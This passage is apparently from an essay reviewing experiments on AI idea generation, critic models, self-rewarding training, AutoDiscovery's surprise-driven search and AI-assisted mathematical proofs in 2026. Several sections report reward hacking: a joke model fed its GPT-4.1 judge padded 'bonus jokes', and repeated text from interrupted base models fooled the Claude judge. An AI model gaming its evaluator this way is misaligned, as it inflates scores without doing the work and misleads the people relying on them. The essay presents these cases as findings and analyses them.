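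A third reader pointed out that actor-critic methods, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another learns to predict their reward, are among the most popular in reinforcement learning. The objector answered that successful actor-critic systems usually get information from outside the system. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, learned from a simple rule that determines who has won. Later games will correct the critic's wrong predictions, but a language model that scores essays for novelty gets no such correction.

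*Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT 4.1*, a post on LessWrong, describes training a proposer on a weak critic's scores. Qwen3-8B wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and reinforcement learning trained Qwen to score higher. When the prompt asked only how funny a joke was, Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. The experimenter then added originality to the criteria, and Qwen wrote absurd jokes with "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rated highly. With a third prompt, the scores rose again and Qwen produced jokes about people being swindled by the devil, but the experimenter did not find the winning jokes funny.

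That is one person's sense of humour, and some readers blamed the prompt or the choice of GPT-4.1. But one of those readers tried to build a better judge and found it surprisingly difficult. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a joke about tracing family history through a sourdough starter, which made no sense to the reader. GPT-4o and Claude both rated it above the most popular joke on a Reddit forum for clean jokes. Gwern's example of judging being easier than creating was laughing at a pun. That may be true for people, but these models could write jokes more easily than they could tell which ones worked.

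### Attempts to build the loop

People had paired random notes before Gwern's essay. Smus used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to look for connections between two notes from a personal collection. The results were often nonsensical and sometimes funny.

By 2025 the models were far more capable, but they still tended to force a connection. In *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas*, Goedecke reports trying o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two Claude 4 models. Given fungal networks and touch screens, a model might propose touch screens that exploit "the networked nature of mycelium" without a workable way to do so. Results improved when he restricted the items to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem to solve.

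When Goedecke repeatedly asked a model for a random concrete fact, it kept returning the same small set, so he had Claude Opus list twenty facts at a time for many disciplines and assembled a collection by hand. He also filled the context with poetry, prose and facts to imitate a person half-thinking about several things. The models ignored the extra text, which he attributed to their training as assistants. This fits the sceptic's claim about compliance training, though Goedecke suspected a better prompt might have worked.

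Goedecke also found that he couldn't judge ideas in fields he didn't know. Once he switched to a problem he understood well, the valuable ideas became obvious, and the system produced a few that were new to him and seemed promising. This is modest evidence that the loop can work, but he had chosen the problem and acted as the final critic. The changes that helped most gave the system a goal, which made it less like daydreaming and more like ordinary prompted research.

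zby, in *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline*, tested whether models could reinvent Gwern's idea. The project used DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released before the essay. They wrote drafts and then essays from combinations of supplied concepts, and a model scored the essays. Five high-scoring essays described a loop with a generator, a verifier and feedback. This shows that the models could assemble the idea from its parts. But someone who already knew the answer had chosen the parts, whereas a daydreaming loop would have to find them among thousands of irrelevant items. The instructions also tell readers to use the scores only for ranking and to check the essays themselves.

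*ReMIND* (2026) describes a related design that starts from a prompt instead of a random pair. A model first answers the prompt with randomness set to zero, then "dreams" at temperatures as high as 10, which make unlikely words much more common. A separate model instance, the judge, extracts the main concept from the dream, and the first model rewrites it as a coherent answer. Because the judge is separate, it has no access to how the dream was produced.

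*Daydream // Residue* (2026) is closer to Gwern's original idea. A timer starts the system, which samples saved articles, notes, feeds and its own earlier output, then looks for the same mechanism in unrelated fields. It keeps only writing that passes a separate evaluation. Most runs produce nothing, which is a good sign in a system meant to be selective. The system kept 18 short pieces dated 14 to 23 May 2026, with titles such as "The Same Force, Named Twice". The project does not report how outside readers rated these pieces or whether any rejected ones were better, so the evaluation could be selecting for quality or just for one kind of essay. A person also curates the corpus, so their interests narrow the choice before the model samples anything.

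### Whether distant pairs make better ideas

The loop relies on random pairs to reach connections that nobody would ask about. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) tested whether unusual starting points lead to more novel ideas on average. Claude Opus 5 developed ideas from typical requests, pairs of concepts far apart in meaning, and other improbable inputs. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each idea with its nearest known equivalent and judged how much was new.

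Typical requests matched or beat every kind of improbable input. Two of the improbable kinds scored lower than typical requests by a margin unlikely to be chance. An input's improbability had almost no correlation with the novelty of the resulting idea (less than 0.2 in either direction). An effect suggested by an earlier eight-item pilot did not replicate.

With about 15 items of each kind, the test could reliably detect only differences of around one standard deviation or more. Both the developer and the judge were Claude models, which may have shared a bias toward conventional ideas. More importantly, the test compared averages, while Gwern's loop depends on rare successes. If 1 distant pair in 10,000 were valuable, a sample of 15 would have about a 0.15% chance of containing one. The result doesn't rule out the loop, but it gives no reason to expect a random pair to be a better starting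 point than an ordinary question. Any advantage would have to come from trying enormous numbers of pairs with a critic good enough to sort them.

### Interrupting a story

Ono Filho's main experiment dealt with a different kind of novelty. He gave base models the opening sentence of a story, such as one about a town with two clocks, and prevented them from ending the text. Each model then continued from its own output for 4,500 tokens. Without help, Qwen3-30B-A3B soon began repeating itself, in one case writing "Highly recommended" for about 2,000 tokens.

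He had built an elaborate system to prevent this. It monitored the text for salient moments, sent them to a judging model, erased parts of the context and returned to earlier themes. He then took it apart and tested 24 conditions, most of them on ten opening sentences. Two simple operations accounted for most of the benefit. One, which he called habituation, divided a token's probability by 1.15 for each time the token had appeared in the previous 512 positions, so five appearances cut the probability by about half. The other, an interruption, inserted a phrase such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name," at regular intervals.

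After generation, Claude Opus 5 read 96-token passages, each with the 600 tokens before it, and scored each passage from 0 to 10. The average scores were as follows.

| Condition | Surprise | Connection with earlier text | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
| Habituation | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| Habituation and an interruption every 150 tokens | 3.02 | 3.68 | 6.12 |
| Original system | 2.70 | 1.85 | 6.02 |

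Part of this improvement came from repeated text. Ono Filho used four interrupting phrases in rotation, and the model began to repeat what it had written the last time each phrase appeared. With interruptions every 150 or 300 tokens, 65% to 80% of the passages after them were mostly verbatim repeats. The original was often too far back for the judge to see, so the repeats could look surprising and well connected. When he counted only fresh passages, the gain from interruptions every 150 tokens fell from 1.42 points to 1.19 for surprise and from 2.37 to 0.71 for connection.

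Nobody had trained the proposer to produce what Claude Opus 5 would approve. Its outputs happened to exploit a weakness in the critic, so keeping the critic secret does not always prevent this kind of error. A critic in a long-running daydreaming loop would have the same problem if it could not search the store for earlier versions of an idea.

The remaining effect on surprise is fairly well supported. It replicated on ten new openings, with the main comparison specified in advance, and appeared in two other base models. Three human readers also ranked the interrupted text as more surprising, but the passages they read came from an earlier version of the test and could include the inserted phrases.

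The interruptions raised the scores because they introduced a new subject. A paragraph break had no detectable effect, and inserting the opening sentence again was as bad as not interrupting at all. Erasing all of the earlier story except the opening sentence at each interruption raised the scores further.

The salience monitor had no meaningful advantage over a clock in choosing when to interrupt. It tracked signs such as a sudden change of topic, a drop in the model's uncertainty or a return to an earlier subject. Interruptions at those moments scored 3.09 for surprise, compared with 3.08 for interruptions timed by a clock at a similar rate. The result applies only to this set of signals, which measured changes in the text but could not detect whether anything important was happening.

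Putting a judge inside the loop did not help either. In the original system, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed 80 moments and approved none. Ono Filho then let Claude Opus 5 cancel an interruption whenever it found the preceding passage surprising and coherent, so that a promising thread could continue. Opus 5 cancelled 40 of 300 interruptions, but the resulting text was no better than with the clock alone, either in short passages or as a whole.

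None of the methods produced a good complete story. No condition averaged above 2.5 on the document-level scores, which also ran from 0 to 10. The whole text scored 0.10 for surprise with interruptions every 150 tokens and 1.40 with habituation alone. A critic that sees one passage at a time can therefore approve every passage of a story that is poor as a whole.

Ono Filho also tried interruptions on a programming problem, where software could test the results. Adding a comment every 300 tokens that suggested a new angle raised distinct working solutions from 1.8 per run to 5.1, but the best solution did not improve. The models wrote these programs without selecting among them, so the experiment does not show whether the extra variety would help in a loop that built on its best attempts.

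### Training a model on its own judgements

In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own answers and learns from the scores, usually over many rounds. This directly tests whether a model's judging can improve its answers without outside help.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that reward a model based on its own outputs, using problems with definite answers, such as those in mathematics. Some of the methods reward the model for being confident. Others have it answer the same question several times and reward the answers that match the majority. Performance rose at first and then fell with every method tested.

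They explain the rise as sharpening, meaning that the model gives its most common answers even more often. Suppose a model gives one answer to each question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If the more common answer is right on 70% of questions and the other is right on the rest, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Training it to always give the more common answer would raise accuracy to 70%. But the model would then never give the right answer to the other 30% of questions, and further training on its own votes could not recover those answers.

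The timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its accuracy, and less on engineering choices. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, even when all the answers the model initially favoured were wrong. He and colleagues therefore think these methods are useful for adapting a model to a narrow task, but not for improving it indefinitely.

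*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a more optimistic theoretical account. The probability that a single round of self-rewarding fails can grow roughly as √(κ/n), where κ measures how poor the starting model is and n is the number of training examples, so four times as many examples would halve it. Repeated rounds do better because the early ones stabilise the model and the influence of its poor start fades. But those early rounds reward the model's own confident outputs rather than try to match an outside preference. A model could become stable this way and still be wrong if its confidence was misplaced, so the theory does not contradict the collapses that He and colleagues observed.

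Some systems also train a model to choose the problems. R-Zero, which He and colleagues describe, rewards a proposer for questions on which a solver is about 50% confident, and penalises repetition. This is a simple way to score how interesting a question is, since such questions are neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. However, a badly worded question can also divide a solver's answers evenly, and the reward alone would not distinguish it from a good one.

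He and colleagues did not test models that judge open-ended work such as essays or research ideas. The joke experiment comes closer, although it used a separate judge, and its scores kept rising while the jokes got no better. The published accounts of daydreaming loops don't report whether the ideas improved from one round to the next, so Gwern's prediction of compounding returns remains untested. He and colleagues found that only self-verification kept improving without a collapse, on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. They call the evidence preliminary, but it supports Gwern's argument when the critic has something definite to check.

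## Replacing the judge with measured surprise or an outside test

A critic needs less judgement when it has something definite to check. Some researchers have therefore replaced the critic's opinion with a measurement of how much each result changes a model's beliefs. Others use tests that plausible wording cannot influence, such as a program that checks proofs. These systems have achieved much more than the daydreaming loops, but a result can be surprising or correct without being important.

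### Searching a dataset for surprises

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that receives a dataset, a description of it and a budget of experiments, but no research question. One copy of a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) proposes an experiment, another states a hypothesis about its outcome, a third writes the code, and others check the results. The system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the results. It then concentrates on lines of enquiry where the results have changed the model's answers.

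Suppose the model answers "true" k times out of n before the experiment and m times out of n afterwards. The system converts these counts into two Beta distributions, each of which spreads belief over every possible probability θ that the data support the hypothesis:

before = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after = Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + (n − k) + (n − m))

The mean of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

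surprise = ∫ after(θ) · ln[after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ

One of the datasets records people's savings and body mass index. Take the invented hypothesis that savers weigh less, and suppose the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test and once afterwards. Its belief moves from Beta(9, 3) to Beta(10, 12), so the mean falls from 9/12 = 0.75 to 10/22 ≈ 0.45. With B and ψ standing for the standard beta and digamma functions, the integral comes to

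ln[B(9, 3) / B(10, 12)] + ψ(10) + 9ψ(12) − 10ψ(22) ≈ 8.871 − 6.446 ≈ 2.43 nats

or about 3.5 bits.

The original system counted a finding as surprising only if the mean crossed 0.5. The search gave every counted finding a reward of 1, regardless of the size of the surprise. If the model initially favoured a hypothesis, its mean crosses 0.5 when k + m is no more than n. To cross, a hypothesis that started with 8 "true" answers out of 10 can keep at most 2 of them, and one that started with all 10 must lose them all. The rule therefore made findings that overturned the model's firmest beliefs the hardest to count, although they might matter most.

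The search builds a tree in which each hypothesis grows out of an earlier one. When the model proposes a new hypothesis, it sees all the experiments on the branch above. The system decides which branch to extend by comparing

priority = (surprising findings in the branch / visits to the branch) + C · √(2 ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, the second favours branches the search has rarely visited, and C sets the balance between them. Suppose branch A has produced 8 surprises in 20 visits, branch B has produced 1 in 5, and their parent has had 25 visits. With C at 1, A scores 0.40 + 0.57 = 0.97 and B scores 0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33, so the search tries B. If B reached 20 visits with 4 surprises, the second terms would be equal and the search would return to A. The system also limits how many offshoots a hypothesis can have,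 and raises the limit as visits accumulate.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the search on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. The number of surprising findings was 5% to 29% higher than with rival searches, and the tree search did best on 17 of the datasets. When o4-mini replaced GPT-4o, the tree search did no better than a greedy search (C = 0), which always follows the most productive branch. The researchers suspect that o4-mini proposed fewer duplicates, which would make a wide search less important.

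They also tried a conventional program that ran simple statistical tests on up to a million subsets of a dataset in under ten minutes. A language model then turned the results into hypotheses, removed duplicates and supplied the beliefs needed to measure surprise. This method found an average of 109 distinct surprises, though many of its findings were shallow. A dataset can evidently contain many things that would surprise a model, and a simple program can find some of them without much intelligence.

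### Whether surprise tracks importance

The designers built the search to maximise surprise to the model, so they needed people to judge whether its findings also surprised humans. They used Prolific, a website for recruiting survey participants, to find people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or natural science. Each participant rated 20 hypotheses, typically in about 20 minutes, and three people rated each hypothesis. The comparison covered 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets and four versions of the search, which each used a different reward.

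| Reward for the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured change in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says the finding is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says the hypothesis is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says the hypothesis is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the change in the model's belief worked far better than asking it whether it was surprised. This is the study's best result because it shows that a model can have usable information about surprise that is missing from its direct answers. Similarly, when summarizing, models followed a ranking of importance that they could not reliably report.

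The published description of the participants as "domain experts" overstates their expertise. A degree in engineering doesn't make someone an expert on savings and weight, and some participants said they were unfamiliar with the dataset they were judging. Familiarity made little difference, though. People found 64% of findings surprising at low familiarity, 66% at medium and 62% at high. The overall figure of 67% is higher than all three, so it can't be a simple average of them.

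The ratings of interest and usefulness are more damaging, because people considered the findings from the search for surprise no more interesting or useful than those from the other searches. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these qualities are too subjective to guide a search. The scores may also have been too uniformly high to separate good findings from dull ones, because a person who spends a minute on a hypothesis can easily agree that the answer would be useful to know. But a simpler explanation is that surprise does not make a finding more important on average.

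Surprise probably won't always match importance. A trial that confirmed the benefits of a promising new drug could change how thousands of doctors treat their patients, but it would earn no reward if the model had already predicted that the drug would work. A fact that every economist knows would earn a reward if GPT-4o got it wrong. The researchers accept that they are expanding one model's knowledge, and they expect the gap between model and human knowledge to shrink as models improve.

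The measure also depends on how the model responds to evidence. In a February 2026 update, the researchers describe testing GPT-4o on the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. Its mean belief in the claim started at 0.96. After it read 25 supporting and 25 opposing statements, the mean fell to 0.51 when the model drew its own conclusion, and to 0.74 when a formula combined its earlier and later answers. The researchers think instruction tuning probably taught the model to rely too heavily on the text in front of it. If so, training for compliance can distort the measurement of surprise as well as the choice of what to mention.

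Most of the surprises were also negative, meaning that the model proposed something plausible and the data failed to support it. After a comparison on hurricane data, *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), which presents a later system, objects that AutoDiscovery measures a change in a model's belief, which need not change how anyone understands the phenomenon. In one of AutoDiscovery's published analyses, data from 80 brain donors showed no sign that education altered the link between Alzheimer's pathology and mental test scores. The result could count as a surprise if the model had expected an effect, although a sample of 80 could easily miss a real one.

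One way to separate importance from surprise is to decide beforehand what there is to find. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) builds its benchmark from artificial causal systems with known mechanisms and checks how many of those mechanisms an agent recovers. This is a reasonable standard for a scientist, though a mechanism can help generate the data without mattering to anyone.

### Being surprised by the same thing twice

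The original AutoDiscovery also compared every hypothesis with the beliefs the model had before the run began. Because it did not update those beliefs with its findings, it could count an unimportant repetition as a discovery. For example, it could score the finding that savers weighed more as surprising, then do the same for the finding that people who ran down their savings weighed less. This is the opposite of the problem in the payments log, where low surprisal concealed an important repetition.

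Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*. Before asking GPT-5 mini for its opinion of a hypothesis, they showed it the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. This reduced the average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses from about 85 by a net 32 or so, or 37%. The earlier findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but also misled the model into new ones, equal to 16% of the original number.

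Human experts found a similar problem. They judged that earlier findings largely implied 13 of 44 supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

Rewarding the search only for surprises that remained after this correction led it to explore different hypotheses, but it found almost the same number of genuine surprises. The reward influenced which branch the search extended, but the system still chose at random among the hypotheses waiting on that branch. The researchers therefore replaced the random choice with a method that skipped hypotheses whose results the earlier findings already suggested, preferred those that differed most from earlier hypotheses, and discarded duplicates during the search.

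This raised the number of corrected surprises by 30.62%, or about 41 in a run of 500 hypotheses. Compared with the old search plus the removal of duplicates, the gain was only about 21, so roughly half of the improvement came from no longer testing the same idea twice. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the new version could skip a hypothesis that deserves retesting because the evidence conflicts. They also measured success by the model's own surprise, so the gain is not evidence that the new findings were more important.

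### The noisy television

An observer that never learns can be surprised by the same input forever, and even one that learns can get stuck on input it can't learn to predict. Early research on artificial curiosity rewarded agents for their prediction errors, on the theory that errors would lead them to unfamiliar places. But an agent with this reward can keep watching a television that shows random static, because it can never predict the next image and so keeps earning the reward. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

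The usual remedy rewards learning progress, which is the fall in error and not the error itself:

reward = previous prediction error − current prediction error

Suppose an agent predicts coin tosses and measures its error as average surprisal. For a fair coin, the error stays at 1 bit per toss. An agent rewarded for error would earn 100 units from 100 tosses and have a reason to continue, while one rewarded for progress, meaning a fall in error, would earn nothing. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the error starts at 1 bit and falls to about 0.47 as the agent learns the bias. The agent rewarded for progress would earn about 0.53 units in total and then have a reason to look elsewhere.

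Bayesian surprise avoids the simplest form of the trap, for the same reason it is near zero for random letters. AutoDiscovery could still earn rewards from noise by testing many hypotheses. If it tested 500 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level, about 25 would pass by chance. A model that had correctly rated those 25 unlikely might then raise its estimates, and each would count as a surprise. Repeating the tests on data not used in the search would catch most of these errors.

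Learning progress doesn't indicate importance either, since an agent could make steady progress by memorising a telephone directory. Progress is also hard to estimate. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding progress worked less well than rewarding error in WorldLLM, a system that improves a language model's predictions about a simulated environment.

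### Five conditions for curiosity

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language model agents explore by chance rather than out of curiosity. Changing the randomness, generating many answers or searching a tree of possibilities varies what a model produces, but doesn't improve its understanding of the world it acts in. They derive five conditions from older research on curiosity.

1. Predict the environment. The agent predicts how the world will respond to its actions, not only what the model itself will write.
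2. Update from interaction. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. Act to learn. It chooses actions partly for what it expects to learn from them.
4. Retain the improvement. What it has learned still affects its actions after the observations have left the context window.
5. Choose what to investigate. It decides for itself what is worth predicting.

Their example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that explores at random might generate many hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious one would keep several rival hypotheses, work out what each predicts, and run the experiment most likely to show which is right. An agent that does this within a subject chosen by people is already curious in the ordinary sense, but open-ended curiosity also requires it to choose what to investigate.

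Amayuelas and colleagues apply the conditions to a number of systems.

| Systems | How they explore | Condition they do not meet |
|---|---|---|
| CDE and CoVo | Reward unusual wording in the model's own answers | Predicting the environment |
| Reflexion and Voyager | Save notes on failures, or a library of skills | Acting to learn |
| AlphaEvolve, FunSearch and The AI Scientist | Search for better solutions or hypotheses within a human framework | Choosing what to investigate |
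| WorldLLM, SENSEI and AutoDiscovery | Act on what they expect to learn | Choosing what to investigate, though AutoDiscovery comes closest |

The verdict on AutoDiscovery overrates the original version. Its findings stayed in the search tree, and the model saw those on the same branch when it proposed new hypotheses. But updating from interaction requires the beliefs used to measure surprise to improve during the run, and they did not. The 2026 version has a much better claim to such updating, because earlier results changed its predictions about later ones.

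The conditions also suggest practical tests. To check whether an agent acts to learn, a researcher could offer it actions that are equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. The preference should disappear when the researcher removes the reward for learning. To check whether the agent retains an improvement, the researcher could clear its context but leave its saved notes, then clear both. Its predictions should get worse only when both are cleared.

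### Whether learning in context is enough

A model's predictions about its environment often improve as observations accumulate in its context window, even though its weights don't change. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this in-context learning can count as predicting the environment and updating from interaction, but they argue that it is not curiosity. The model does not choose its actions in order to learn from them, and the improvement disappears when the observations leave the window. They add that different prompting or sampling cannot fix either problem.

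That last claim seems too strong. An operator could tell an agent to predict the results of several experiments, run the one that would best separate its hypotheses, and save the conclusion in a file. The proposed tests could then show whether the agent behaved as the conditions require. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments efficiently in *TasteVal*, which suggests that some models could do it.

The revised AutoDiscovery already does much of this with a fixed model. Software stores the findings outside the context, shows the model the relevant ones, and uses the resulting predictions to decide which hypotheses to skip. WorldLLM also keeps the weights fixed, and it keeps its hypotheses in ordinary language. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves credit it with meeting the first four conditions. Learning in context therefore seems enough when the surrounding software supplies a memory and a rule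 for choosing what to do next.

Choosing what to put back into the context is harder. In runs of 800 experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found that showing the model every earlier finding worked less well than showing it the 25 most similar, and used more than eight times as many tokens. But similarity is a crude guide to relevance, since a finding about savings could explain a result about health even if the two descriptions had few words in common. The agent depends more on this selection as the store of findings grows. Amayuelas and colleagues suspect that lasting learning on a large scale may eventually require changes to the weights.

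They answer two other objections more briefly. The first is that agents with tools already interact with the world. They reply that interaction is necessary, but an agent can observe something without learning from it. They cite an experiment by Engländer and colleagues in which agents discovered useful information and failed to act on it. The second objection is that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. They reply that it usually does so between tasks, too late to help the agent with what it has just seen.

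None of this explains how an agent should choose its subject, which is the closest of the five conditions to autonomous salience detection. Amayuelas and colleagues want agents that can propose their own benchmark, measure of success or field of study. That is a demanding standard, since few human scientists do this often and most work on questions inherited from a supervisor or a discipline. The standard is also too weak in one respect, because it doesn't require agents to choose well. In Szeider's experiment, o3 originated its own subject when it chose ant colonies, but a program that picked an encyclopaedia page at random would also originate its own subject.

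### What an outside test leaves undecided

AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist both work within limits that people set, but they evaluate their results differently. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score well on an automatic test. The AI Scientist proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the original version used a language model to judge qualities such as interest and novelty, and its successor had a person filter the hypotheses.

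An automatic score is much harder to game than a model's opinion, because describing a slow program elegantly does not make it run faster. But the score covers only what someone chose to include, so the person who writes it has already done most of the salience detection. If a user asks for the fastest program and forgets to measure memory use, AlphaEvolve can select one that needs an impossibly large computer.

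Mathematics has an even stricter test. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so a system can discard invalid proofs without relying on anyone's opinion. In the arithmetic of the daydreaming loop, the share of bad ideas that pass falls almost to zero if "bad" means false. Lean hardly helps if "bad" means unimportant, because it would accept all of the roughly 10⁸⁰ sums of two 40-digit numbers.

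The mathematical results of 2026 largely avoided this difficulty by starting from problems that people already considered important.

| Result | Who chose the problem | What tested the result | Who had recognised its importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture, July | A mathematician | Independent mathematicians | Mathematicians, decades earlier |
| Bound on the zeta zeros, August | A staff member chose the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude moved to a related problem | Claude's subagents, mathematicians and Lean | Mathematicians, who already tracked the figure |
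| OpenAI's collection, October | OpenAI gave its model a list | Lean, for some of the proofs | Mostly whoever had posed the problems |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | A mathematician | Lean | Mathematicians, since the nineteenth century |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, December | Unclear | Lean, for one of two proofs | Mathematicians, long before |

Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture while he watched the football World Cup final. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he thanked his friend Akhil Mathew, a Chicago mathematician, for proposing the problem. The model therefore did not need to decide that the conjecture was worth working on.

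OpenAI chose problems on a larger scale. In October, it released an internal model's results on open problems, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The model therefore usually needed no human guidance once it had a problem. People mainly contributed the list, which drew on the judgement of everyone who had thought one of those questions worth asking.

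Alpöge posed the question of the Riemann hypothesis and also helped direct the search for a proof. He had been interested in the problem since his student days, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). By his account, he started the search in an easier mathematical setting and then moved it to one where two ideas might be combined. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because both of them chose directions, we can't infer from the result how well Claude would have chosen alone.

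This proof is also an example of how little formal checking helps to identify what matters. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no conventional paper. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed that every step was valid. But Williams expected mathematicians to spend months studying the code to learn how the proof works, and thought it was too early to say whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere. Lean checks routine steps and new ideas in the same way, so someone still has to find any new ideas in the code.

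The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture says that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly. An internal OpenAI model disproved it in six papers dated 4 December 2026. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean has checked one counterexample and that the papers describe infinitely many. It is unclear who gave the model this problem, but the problem's importance was well known. Kim Morrison called it the last great problem of geometric topology.

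In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was especially excited that one of the two proofs used "lasagna modules", mathematical tools Morrison had helped invent. Lean had checked only the other proof, so Morrison began a project to formalise the lasagna proof and invited others to use their AI systems on it. The theorem was already settled, so a system designed only to determine whether the conjecture was true would have had no reason to continue, but the work was still important to a mathematician who wanted to know whether a particular method worked.

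### When the system changes the question

Among these results, the August session comes closest to a system choosing its own problem. Jarred Sumner asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of them do. Claude raised this figure to 67.2% by combining recent work by four mathematicians with a paper from 2000. Scientific American called this the first major advance by AI on the distribution of prime numbers, but noted that it brought the hypothesis no closer to a solution.

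Claude recognised that a failed attempt had produced something valuable, which went beyond solving an assigned problem. It also had to judge which ideas were worth pursuing. Anthropic reports that of the 60 or so subagents, two developed the central ideas with contributions from 13 others, while 30 tried and failed to develop new ideas.

However, the new problem was close to the old one and already had a measure of success. Mathematicians had spent decades raising the proven share of zeros on the line, so any model familiar with the literature could recognize 67.2% as a large improvement on 41.6%. Claude had to notice that its work applied to this question, but it did not have to work out for itself that the question was important.
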